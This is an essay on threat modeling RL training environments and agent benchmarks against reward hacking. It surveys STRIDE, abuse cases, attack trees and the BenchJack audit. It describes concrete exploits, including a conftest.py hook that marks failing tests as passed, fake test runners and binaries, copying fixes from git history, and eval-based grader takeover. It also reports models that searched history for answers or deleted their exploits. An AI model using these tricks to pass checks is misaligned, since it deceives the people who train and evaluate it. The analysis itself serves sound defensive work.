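# Threat modeling reinforcement learning environments against optimizers that out-search human red teams

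## How threat modeling works and what a reinforcement learning environment exposes

Threat modeling means working out, usually before a system goes into use, how someone could attack it and what its builders should do about each attack. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with a program, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. An RL environment consists of the task, the files and tools the model works with, and the scoring program.

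If the scoring program has a gap, the model can learn to earn the score without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Security engineers use threat modeling to look for similar gaps in other systems, which means writing down in advance how people could abuse them. They developed this practice against human attackers, who tire, cost money and try a limited number of things, whereas a model in training may make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

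### Drawing the system and asking what can go wrong

*What is threat modeling?*, a section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto that a group of practitioners wrote in 2020, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Microsoft's version has four matching steps, which Shostack lists in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* as diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation. For mitigation, he prefers redesign, then standard defenses such as access control lists, then custom defenses (with caution), and finally accepting the risk.

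For example, an online shop sells a jacket for $200, and its refund policy promises the full price back as soon as the carrier scans the returned parcel.

Threat modelers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, builds the diagram from processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges) and data flows (data moving between any of these). In the shop, the customer and the carrier are interactors, the returns service is a process, the order database is a data store, and the carrier's scan message is a data flow.

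They add a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line between the parts of the system the designer trusts and the parts the designer does not. Shostack describes it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. When Hernan and colleagues revise a sample diagram of a sales database, they erase all the detail on the salespeople's laptops and leave bare interactors, because an attacker does not have to use the official software or follow its protocol. In the shop's diagram, the scan message crosses a trust boundary. The message shows only that a box with a certain label has moved, but the returns service pays out as though the jacket had come back.

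Once the team has a diagram, it needs prompts for what could go wrong. The best-known set is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced in *The threats to our products* (1999) for Microsoft's product teams to use in the design phase. Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE* reports that the article ran in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade. The article distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A threat is any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system, a vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action that exploits the vulnerability. The six letters of STRIDE name six kinds of threat, and Hernan and colleagues pair each with the security property it violates.

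| Threat | Property at stake | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Logging in as another customer and redirecting her refund |
| Tampering | Integrity | Raising the recorded price of an order before returning it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying receipt of a parcel when the shop has no proof of delivery |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Reading other customers' card details |
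| Denial of service | Availability | Filing so many claims that the returns desk stops working |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining a clerk's power to approve refunds |

The team then goes through the diagram, checking every process against all six threats, every data store and data flow against tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and every interactor against spoofing and repudiation. Shostack says these pairings came from an unpublished analysis of recorded vulnerabilities, and he does not claim that they fit every organization.

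The STRIDE categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges, and some abuses fit none of them well. A customer who returns a box of scrap instead of the product has logged in under her own name, altered no record and gained no privilege. This could count as spoofing, since the box passes for a return, but only under a loose definition. Hernan and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every part of the diagram proves nothing about the system as a whole, because components that each resist spoofing may no longer do so once they are connected.

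### Abuse cases and misuse cases

STRIDE starts from the parts of a system, while an abuse case starts from a harm and works backward. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted the abuse case from the use case, a written account of one complete interaction between a system and its users. It defines an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors in which the results harm the system, one of the actors or a stakeholder. An intruder who learns a secret session key completes an abuse case only by doing something harmful with it, such as posting it on a public website.

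One abuse case covers a family of routes to the same harm, potentially one for each component an attacker might exploit, because the analyst does not know in advance where the flaws will be. It also includes the minimum privilege needed to cause the harm and the range of higher privileges the designers intend to address.

McDermott and Fox describe an attacker's resources, skills and objectives in far more detail than a use case describes a customer. Their example is a university security laboratory that students reach over the internet. One of its attackers, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and gives up on a target after about 24 hours. Another, the "Nazgul", has an organization's budget, may be able to rehearse on a copy of the system and may spend up to 90 days. Designers use these limits to "refute" each abuse case by arguing that the actor cannot carry it out.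 A 40-bit encryption key is enough to refute an abuse case involving the Script Kiddie but not one involving the Nazgul. McDermott and Fox propose testing the system by having a team with the same skills and resources as the actor attack it.

They deliberately keep their models ambiguous and incomplete, and say the models are unsuitable for high assurance work. They also consider it a fault to have too many abuse cases, which they say commonly comes from including cases that are possible but unlikely. Still, they urge caution in dismissing a case as unlikely.

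The misuse case is closely related to the abuse case but has its own notation. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, define it as "a function that the system should not allow". McDermott and Fox keep abuse on a separate diagram, whereas Sindre and Opdahl draw misuse beside ordinary use and show how the two connect. A misuse case can include a legitimate function, and a legitimate function can prevent or detect a misuse case. Sindre and Opdahl observe that many threats need little more than the system's normal functionality, which the shared diagram makes easy to see. Their written template also has a field for the business rules that a misuse case touches, because a weakly worded rule may turn out to have made the misuse possible.

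The shop's entry might describe a customer who orders the jacket, asks for a return label, sticks it on a box of scrap and posts it. The carrier scans the box and the shop refunds $200. The misuser profile is anyone with a printer. The fault lies in the related business rule, "refund on carrier scan".

### Attack trees and the cheapest route

An attack tree organizes many such routes under one goal. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it below. Children of an OR node are alternatives, any one of which will do. Children of an AND node are steps that the attacker must complete together. The analyst assigns values to the leaves and passes them upward. If the value is cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children:

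cost(OR) = min(c₁, c₂, …)  cost(AND) = c₁ + c₂ + …

With invented prices, a tree for the refund policy looks like this:

- **Keep the jacket and get $200 back (OR): $15**
  - Return a box without the jacket (AND): $15
    - Print the return label: $0
    - Post scrap of the right weight: $15
  - Dispute the card payment (AND): $45
    - Forge evidence of non-delivery: $40
    - File the dispute: $5
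  - Have a warehouse worker log a false return (AND): $150
    - Find a willing worker: $50
    - Pay the bribe: $100

The root costs $15, so the shop loses money to anyone willing to spend that much. If the shop starts refunding only after a clerk has opened the box and seen a jacket, the thief has to add a counterfeit at $60, which raises the cost of that branch from $15 to $75. The root rises only to $45, because the card dispute is now the cheapest route. Schneier's own example, a safe, works the same way. Paying more to the person who knows the combination raises the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person.

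Because each OR node takes the minimum of its alternatives, a forgotten one can only make the true value of the root lower than the calculated value. If nobody at the shop thought of a worn jacket from a charity shop ($20, plus $15 postage), the tree gives $45 when the real figure is $35. Even with every price right, the calculated cost is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier's remedy is to hand the tree to someone else, let them add nodes, and repeat, possibly over several months. He grants that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

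The prices also depend on the attacker. Schneier's bored graduate students will not bribe or blackmail anyone, so a defender who worries only about them can ignore those branches. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that the estimates change when a skilled intruder does the work himself, and that hours may then be a better unit than money.

### Why engineers look for logic flaws with scenarios

Some defects are errors in any program, so a testing tool can search for them without knowing what the program is for. One is the buffer overrun, a recurring example in Kohnfelder and Garg, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. An attacker can use it to run their own code. A tool can search for such memory errors by matching risky patterns in the code, or by feeding the program malformed input and watching for crashes.

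The refund loophole is a logic flaw: every component works as built, but the rules permit an outcome the designer did not want. The carrier scans a genuine label, the returns service receives a valid message, and the bank transfers the right amount. Nothing crashes, and a log of the fraud looks like a log of an honest return. A vulnerability scanner has no signature to match, because the mistake is treating proof that a box moved as proof that the jacket came back, and only someone who knows what the shop wants can recognize it. Engineers therefore look for logic flaws by starting with an unwanted outcome, such as a customer who ends up with both the jacket and the money, and asking which sequence of permitted steps would lead to it.

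### The parts of a reinforcement learning environment

In an RL environment for programming, for example, the task is a written instruction, such as to repair a function that converts dates. The workspace is typically an isolated container with a copy of the code, and the tools are a command line and an editor. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything so far. One complete attempt, from reading the instruction to submitting the work, is a rollout. A verifier then examines what the rollout left behind and returns a number, the reward. In this example, it runs twenty tests and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. In other environments, the verifier is a second model acting as a judge.

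Next comes the policy update. Write τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward and θ for the policy's adjustable parameters. Training searches for the θ that makes the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from the policy

One common family of methods samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. Actions from rollouts above the average become more probable, and actions from rollouts below it less so, in proportion to the gap. (Some variants rescale the gap, which leaves its sign alone.)

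Suppose that of sixteen rollouts, eight repair the function, seven fail, and one passes the tests by a trick. The average reward is 9/16, or 0.5625, and the trick gets the same advantage (reward minus the average) as each real repair, +0.4375. On a harder task, where the other fifteen rollouts all fail, the average is 0.0625. The trick then gets +0.9375 and is the only behavior the update reinforces.

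Let V(τ) be 1 when a rollout τ does the task as its designer intended and 0 otherwise. Reward hacking is earning R = 1 while V = 0, and an exploit is a way to do this. The update doesn't use V, so the designer has to write a verifier that makes R match V as closely as possible, just as the shop has to write a refund rule that requires the jacket to have been returned.

A security engineer could draw this environment with the symbols already described. The policy is an interactor, the workspace is a data store that it can write to, and the verifier is a process that reads from that store. The main trust boundary runs between the workspace and the verifier, which is awkward because a verifier that tests code usually has to run what the policy wrote. If the test files sit in the workspace with write access, the policy can change them. If the verifier checks only whether the test process ended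 without an error code, the submitted code can end the process early and report success. Both attacks fit STRIDE's tampering category reasonably well, and tighter isolation deals with them. A function that stores the answers to all twenty tests is harder to classify. Like the box of scrap, it breaks no permission, and the verifier runs exactly as designed.

### What the method assumes about the attacker

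Threat modeling, as its founders described it, assumes that the attacker has a limited budget and a motive, uses mostly known techniques, and attacks after release. A policy in training departs from all four assumptions, though to different degrees.

Refuting an abuse case depends on the attacker's budget. McDermott and Fox could dismiss a case if it needed more time than the actor's 24 hours or 90 days. A policy's budget is the number of rollouts in the run, which the environment's designers supply themselves. If a policy finds an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts and the run has 200,000, we would expect the exploit to occur twenty times at a constant rate. But the rate will rise, because each rewarded occurrence makes the next more likely. The designers also can't follow the advice to test with a team that matches the attacker's resources if they use only people, because no group of reviewers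 will make 200,000 attempts by hand.

The budget is still finite, so attack trees remain somewhat useful. Schneier allows a node's value to be a probability. An exploit that needs three independent steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance, would turn up on average once in a million rollouts, or 0.2 times in that run. But steps in a real workspace are often neither rare nor independent. For example, a careful programmer would read the test files anyway.

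Defenders can usually use motive to prune the tree. For example, they don't expect the graduate students to commit blackmail. But an exploit in training requires no malice or plan. The policy only has to produce the actions sometimes and the verifier has to reward them, so the defender can't dismiss an exploit by arguing that nobody would bother. Earlier training may have made a policy unlikely to cheat, but updates can change that starting probability. Older methods already make some room for threats without a malicious human. McDermott and Fox allow non-human actors, Sindre and Opdahl note that some misuse happens by accident, and Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* extends the idea beyond human agents.

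The pairing of threats with diagram elements came from past vulnerabilities, and Hernan and colleagues describe the essence of the practice as learning from mistakes to avoid repeating them. This works well against attackers who reuse what has worked before. A language model has probably been trained on descriptions of many published exploits and may well reuse them too, but the update doesn't favor known tricks over new ones, because only the verifier's output counts. The policy also gets feedback from the real target after every attempt, whereas the Nazgul had at best a copy to practice on.

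The assumption about timing fails most clearly. Kohnfelder and Garg wanted product teams to identify threats during design, and assumed attackers would arrive once customers had the product. An RL environment is in use during training, and the attack is part of its normal operation. A shop that closes its loophole has lost some jackets, but a designer who repairs a verifier halfway through a run still has a policy that has learned to cheat, and may have to go back to an earlier saved copy. However, the designer can record the attacker's every action, stop it at any moment and rewind it, which a shopkeeper can't do with a thief.

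A designer who writes abuse cases for an environment before training is using a method built for human attackers. Software teams have always worked from incomplete lists and relied on attackers being too few, too busy or too cautious to find everything the lists missed. It is not yet clear whether a list that people write in advance still protects an environment when the attacker is the policy itself, which searches at the scale of a training run and learns from every success.

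## The case for listing exploits by class

A list of individual exploits will always be too short for an attacker that makes 200,000 attempts. One response is to list causes instead. Suppose the policy and the verifier run in the same container. The policy could swap the test runner for a fake one, write the reward file itself or change what the tests report, and each of these has more variants than a reviewer could list. But they all depend on the policy being able to reach the verifier, so a reviewer who lists that cause can block every variant, including ones nobody has imagined, by separating the two.

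Listing exploits by class only works if exploits have few causes and those causes recur from one environment to the next. If they do, the size of the policy's search matters much less, because no number of attempts will make an exploit work once its cause is gone.

### A threat model of a bug-repair environment

SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bugs from open-source projects, is a good model for an environment in which a policy learns to repair code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe how it works. An agent receives a bug report from GitHub and submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. A training environment with the same design has five data flows:

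1. The bug report and a copy of the project enter the workspace, where the policy reads and edits files.
2. The policy's patch goes from the workspace to a test container.
3. The original test files enter the test container and overwrite any that the policy changed.
4. PyTest, a standard Python testing program, runs the tests and sends its log to a parser outside the container.
5. The parser sends a reward of 1 or 0 to the training program.

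The patch crosses a trust boundary because the policy wrote it. The log crosses one too, because PyTest has loaded the policy's code by the time it prints the log. A reviewer might miss this and treat the log as trusted, since the harness (the software that runs the evaluation) builds the test container. Another boundary separates the workspace from anything that contains the answer, such as the project's later history or the internet. At that boundary, the designer has to worry about what reaches the policy rather than what the policy sends out.

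Going through the diagram with STRIDE gives at least one threat per letter.

| Threat | In the bug-repair environment |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake program takes the test runner's name and prints passing results |
| Tampering | A configuration file in the patch rewrites the outcome of every test |
| Repudiation | The exploit deletes itself after running, which leaves reviewers a clean workspace |
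| Information disclosure | The project's version history contains the developers' own fix |
| Denial of service | The patch stops the run before any test reports, and the verifier counts an empty list of results as a pass |
| Elevation of privilege | The verifier runs text from the policy as code, with the verifier's own permissions |

Tampering has the clearest worked example. SWE-bench's harness restores every test file that appears in the developers' own test patch, so a policy gains nothing by editing those files, but the harness doesn't restore others. PyTest automatically loads a file called conftest.py from the project's root folder, which programmers use for shared setup. Wang and colleagues built an exploit with a nine-line conftest.py and no repair. The file registers a hook, a function that PyTest calls as it records each test's result. The hook changes the result to "passed" and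 deletes the error message. The tests still run and fail, but the log lists them as passed, and the parser reads the log correctly. This exploit passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose tests people had checked by hand.

The harness's designers had evidently thought about tampering, since they restored the test files, but conftest.py wasn't on their list of protected files. A reviewer looking for causes would have asked which process writes the log and whether the policy's code runs inside it. Those questions cover conftest.py and every other file that Python or pytest loads automatically.

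The other rows have precedents too. Wang and colleagues demonstrated spoofing on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. After the agent finishes, the verifier downloads a testing tool into the agent's container. The exploit replaces the download program with one that delivers a fake installer. This installs a fake testing tool that prints passing results and writes a 1 to the reward file.

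Terminal-Bench's harness was open to denial of service because it checked whether every result in its list was a pass, which is true of an empty list. Crashing a verifier only helps the policy if the designer has made this kind of mistake, so the remedy is to count every failed check as a failed task.

AgentBench, a collection of mixed tasks, allowed elevation of privilege. Its grader for database questions passed the agent's final answer to Python's eval function, which runs text as code. One answer could replace the grader's comparison function with one that always returned true, so every later answer would pass. For repudiation, Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its Mythos Preview model, which describes a model deleting its exploit after running it.

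A policy in training found the information disclosure route. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, reports that a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. The new score of about 64% would have topped the leaderboard. The task images contained the project's full history in git, a version-tracking tool, and the agent had searched it for the reference solution. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. It makes a score misleading because a programmer fixing a live bug has no future solution to copy.

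### The threat with no letter

Suppose the bug is in a function that converts dates, and none of its twenty tests uses 29 February. The policy submits a patch that gets every leap day wrong, but the tests pass and the reward is 1. All six of STRIDE's security properties still hold, because nobody has impersonated anything, altered the tests, read a secret, crashed the verifier or gained a permission, and the record of what happened is complete and accurate.

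Tests often accept incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%) that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Most of these patches were probably unintentional errors, but a training run using the original tests would still have rewarded them.

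Abuse cases handle this better, because the analyst starts with the harm and doesn't need a broken security property. For the bug-repair environment, the main ones are:

- **The bug remains because the tests never judged the code.** The policy needs only the ability to submit a patch. It could delete the failing tests, rewrite their outcomes or replace the test runner. To refute the case, the designer has to show that nothing in a patch can affect the log except by making the code right or wrong.
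- **The bug remains although the tests ran properly.** The policy again needs only to submit a patch. It could store the expected answers or repair only the inputs that the tests check. Here the designer has to show that the tests reject plausible wrong patches.
- **The policy copied the fix.** The policy needs read access to the version history or a route to the internet. The designer has to show that the answer is not available from either.

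*ImpossibleBench* provides a way to check for the first two harms. It changes coding tasks from existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written description. A model that follows the description must fail the tests, so a pass shows that the model prioritized passing them over following the description.

### Why patching one leaf leaves the root reachable

In a collection of command-line tasks called SETA, task 1219 involves a server that takes browser screenshots at three screen sizes without a monitor. The agent must install and configure a virtual display so that xrandr, a program that reports available resolutions, lists all three. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told AI agents to pass such tasks without solving them, and the agents found three independent ways to pass this one. As an attack tree:

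- **Pass the verifier without a working display (OR)**
  - Fake packages: build empty packages with the names of the required driver and tools, so that the package manager lists them as installed
  - Fake process: start a dummy program that looks like the display server in the list of running processes, and write files that make the startup script appear to have succeeded
  - Fake binary: replace xrandr with a script that prints the three resolutions

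As in the shop's refund tree, closing one branch leaves the others open. If the designer discovers the fake binary and adds a check that xrandr is genuine, the policy can still earn the reward with fake packages or a fake process. Patching all three would stop the known exploits but would not stop a fourth that the designer hasn't found.

Looking for causes means asking what the leaves have in common. Let a, b and c stand for the three fakes, each true if the policy can carry it out. Let W be true if the verifier takes its evidence from a machine that the policy can rewrite. Each fake works only when W is true, so:

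root = (W ∧ a) ∨ (W ∧ b) ∨ (W ∧ c) = W ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c)

If the designer makes W false, all three branches close, along with any others that depend on it.

That is difficult in this task because the policy has to install software, which requires control of the machine. The verifier could bring its own copy of xrandr and connect to the display from outside. Empty packages and a fake binary would then be useless, and a dummy process wouldn't answer its queries. But a policy might write a program that answers xrandr's queries without displaying anything, so knowing the cause only narrows the search for a fix.

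Zhong and colleagues also report that similar exploits recur across tasks and benchmarks. Agents repeatedly read answers from unguarded files and replaced system programs with scripts. This supports the claim that reviewers can plan around a fairly short list of causes.

### BenchJack's eight classes and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest attempt at such a list. They reviewed published cases of reward hacking and looked for the root cause of each in security terms. One case was IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying real fixes from git history. They also drew on the flaws collected in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the causes into eight classes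 and checked by hand that the classes covered every problem in their review.

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a network-management benchmark, keeps 5,000 questions and answers in its public code repository |
| Code execution in the evaluator | AgentBench runs part of the agent's answer as Python |
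| Prompt injection of an AI judge | WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions with nothing to separate them |
| Weak string matching | WebArena can accept one answer that lists every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no" |
| Evaluation logic gaps | MLE-bench, a machine learning benchmark, turns a grader crash into a missing score, which does not count as a failure |
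| Trust in untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, reads the reward from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench's database worker has root access and can control the host machine's containers |

The classes describe trust, isolation and privilege in general terms, so they don't depend on a particular testing tool. The classes can also combine. For example, internet access may be harmless until somebody posts the answers online, and root access matters most when another flaw gives the agent something to attack.

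Wang and colleagues then turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, thirty yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before release. The questions cover isolation, input handling, AI judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Some involve design decisions, such as running the evaluation code outside the agent's container, while others require experiments, such as submitting an empty response to every task and investigating any score above zero. To answer one of the questions, reviewers look at each input the scorer reads and consider what would happen if the agent controlled it, which is close to checking every data flow that crosses a trust boundary.

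Answering thirty questions takes time, and each new benchmark or revision needs a fresh pass. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to carry out the audit in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the scoring code and task files, and maps where data that the evaluated model controls enters the evaluator.
2. **Flaw scan.** It marks each of the eight classes as present, absent or uncertain, cites evidence from the code, and records which tasks each flaw affects and how severe it is.
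3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that tries to earn the highest possible score without solving any tasks, then refines the program using the results.

Standard code scanners help in the first two stages. A search for `eval` will find many places where a grader runs untrusted text. Wang and colleagues found scanning rules less effective for logic errors, which include prompt injection of judges and gaps in evaluation logic.

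The last stage matters because a score is much easier to check than a list of suspected flaws. The rules are meant to limit BenchJack to what a model could do in a real evaluation. It must start the benchmark the official way, can't modify it beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during the run.

### What the audit found

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, and near-perfect scores on nine of them.

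| Benchmark | Tasks passed without solving them | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Trust in untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | All | Isolation failure |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 | Isolation failure |
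| OSWorld (desktop computing) | 369 of 369 | Trust in untrusted output |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Answers shipped with the test, weak string matching |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Answers shipped with the test, evaluation logic gaps |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Code execution in the evaluator |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Code execution in the evaluator |

These results are good evidence that a few kinds of flaw account for most exploits. Isolation failure or trust in untrusted output is a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. In the other four, a main flaw is answers shipped with the test or code execution in the evaluator.

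BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than code execution and logic gaps, but they tended to be exploitable on every task at once, while the others often took separate work for each task. A reviewer with one afternoon should therefore start with whatever all the tasks share, such as the container, the test runner and the file that holds the reward.

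MLE-bench shows why listing a class of exploits can be more useful than describing a single one. Its tasks come from past machine learning competitions, and the designers put the test answers in a folder that the agent had no permission to read. But they had created the test set by splitting public data with a fixed random seed, and the splitting code was inside the container. An agent could download the original data, repeat the split and recover the answers without opening the folder. A reviewer would have been more likely to catch this by looking for any route to the answers than by checking for access to the folder, which was correctly blocked.

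The audit measures whether someone can exploit a benchmark, not whether models do. BenchJack could also read the benchmark's source code, which a policy in training usually can't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might find some of these exploits hard to construct.

The WebArena result of 812 out of 812 probably overstates what a real policy could achieve. To run the exploit, BenchJack replaced the evaluated model with a stand-in program. For tasks that use an AI judge, the stand-in also received the judge's calls and answered "correct", whereas a real policy doesn't control the judge's answers.

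### How the earlier checklist differs

Zhu and colleagues had already published the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task setup, seven had flaws in judging outcomes, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results.

They wanted to measure accurately, so they looked for scores that were too low as well as too high. In OSWorld, for example, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. BenchJack was not designed to look for scores that are too low. Such faults matter in training environments because the policy gets no reward for correct work, which makes any exploit that passes relatively more rewarding.

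The older checklist also covers the weak-test problem more directly. Two of its items are to verify the quality of test cases, for instance by hand, and to measure it, for instance by code coverage. None of BenchJack's thirty questions directly covers whether a coding task's tests would reject a plausible but wrong patch, even though Wang and colleagues say their logic-gap class includes scorers that reward easier properties than the task requires.

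Zhu and colleagues also found serious exploits. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. The password stopped an agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them with a test that always passes, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent that did nothing passed all of them.

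For WebArena, Zhu and colleagues estimated that flaws inflated scores by at most 5.2%, while BenchJack passed every task. The gap is large even allowing for the stand-in judge. This is probably mainly because they measured the effect of particular flaws, whereas BenchJack combined flaws to get the highest score it could, which is closer to what training does.

Checklists seem to work best alongside trial runs. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. To answer an item about showing that tasks are solvable, they ran mock attacks and noticed that agents always passed one kind of task because they could contact a supposedly off-limits server directly, without attacking the application. After the team closed this route, success rates fell by 10%. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied the same checklist to an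 environment for scientific machine learning, but credits a pilot study with exposing the shortcuts that the final design closes. A checklist item prompted the trial runs only in the case of CVE-Bench.

### Whether the findings confirm the list

All 219 flaws fit into BenchJack's eight classes, but this is partly circular as evidence for the classes. Wang and colleagues derived the classes from past incidents, then gave them to the agent as instructions for what to look for. The scan prompt covers only those eight classes, and the agent has to label each finding with one of them, so every finding would have fit even if other kinds of flaw existed. Wang and colleagues say the classes may not be exhaustive for new kinds of evaluation.

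The exploits are much less open to this objection, because whether a program gets a near-perfect score without solving the tasks doesn't depend on the label its authors give it. The classes also proved useful on benchmarks that weren't used to derive them. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench date from 2026, so they were too new for Zhu and colleagues to have reviewed, and neither is among the incidents that Wang and colleagues cite as their starting point. Both contained the same mistakes as earlier benchmarks, and searching for those mistakes was enough to find an exploit. This shows that the listed causes recur, which is half of the case for listing by class, but it doesn't show that the list is close to complete.

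It is hard to tell whether the list is complete because some classes are very broad. "Evaluation logic gaps" could describe almost any case in which a scorer gives the wrong answer. The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues label the SWE-bench Verified exploit as trust in untrusted output in their results table, as isolation failure in their list of examples, and as a logic gap combined with untrusted output in their detailed write-up. All three labels are reasonable, but labels this flexible will fit most new exploits after the fact.

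Broader classes cover more exploits but give reviewers less to search for. A reviewer can search for a narrow class such as "the grader calls eval on the agent's text", but that class covers nothing else. A class as broad as "logic gaps" misses little, but telling a reviewer to look for logic gaps is not much more helpful than telling them to look for mistakes.

A fairer test would fix the list first, then collect exploits from attackers who had never seen it. Independent reviewers would sort the exploits into classes, with "none of these" as an option, and record whether the matching checklist question would have led a designer to the flaw beforehand. High agreement between reviewers would show that the classes have clear meanings, and a low share of "none of these" would be evidence that the exploits have few causes.

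Even with a complete list of causes, someone would still have to find each instance. A designer can protect all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by separating the tests from the policy's code once. But a single entry such as "the tests are too weak" can cover up to 500 different problems, because each task has its own tests and someone has to work out what each set fails to check.

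## The case that no list can keep up with an optimizer

A checklist contains only the exploits that people have seen or imagined. Training searches a much larger set of behaviors, so a sceptic expects the policy to find an exploit that isn't on the list, and to find another once the designer adds that one. On this view, listing classes of exploits instead of individual ones only delays the problem, because people choose the classes too.

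Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in a dialogue about computer security and in several articles on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and other subjects. He was writing about future AI systems far more capable than people, not about training environments. But his argument also applies to RL on a flawed verifier, because it depends only on there being a search and a goal that doesn't quite match what the designer wants.

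### Patches and their nearest neighbors

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. With more computing power, it discovers that heroin would work better. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize all prohibited drugs, and it plans research into a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to have a separate machine do it, then hired humans, then plans an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After the last patch, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could make brains produce their own opiates.

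Let Uᵢ be the AI's goal in round i and Xᵢ the option that scores best under it. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Whatever made Xᵢ score well is still part of the goal, so when the set of available options grows, the new best option is likely to be a close neighbor of Xᵢ that narrowly avoids the penalty.

Coding environments also have closely related exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technology company Xiaomi's report on training its models of that name, lists five from tasks in which the policy had to repair a bug that the project's developers had already fixed. Some rollouts installed a newer release and read its source code. Others downloaded the corrected file, cloned the current repository, read the discussion of the original bug, or looked up which newer versions existed. A rule against cloning would have left the other four routes open. Xiaomi isolated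 the containers from the network, which addresses the cause of all five. The fix could still survive inside the container in build logs, compiled files and caches, so Xiaomi cleaned those as well.

Yudkowsky expects the pattern only when three conditions hold. The AI's search must be able to reach X′ when something blocks X, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every neighbor of X, and the designer must lack an exact test of success. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can examine every square and confirm that none of them is a substitute for the center. Chess has far too many positions to examine, but it fails the third condition because a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

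A policy with a command line meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the task. A verifier that checks a formal proof is close to the chess case, at least if the statement to prove is the right one, whereas twenty tests of a date function check only a sample of the behavior the designer wants. So even on its own terms, the argument is stronger for some environments than for others.

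In the comments on the article, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul agrees with most of this but doubts that it matters much. He expects sensible researchers to build something else because maximizing a goal while excluding some bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks so hopeless. But environment designers do work this way. They reward passing tests, discover an exploit, add a check and resume training.

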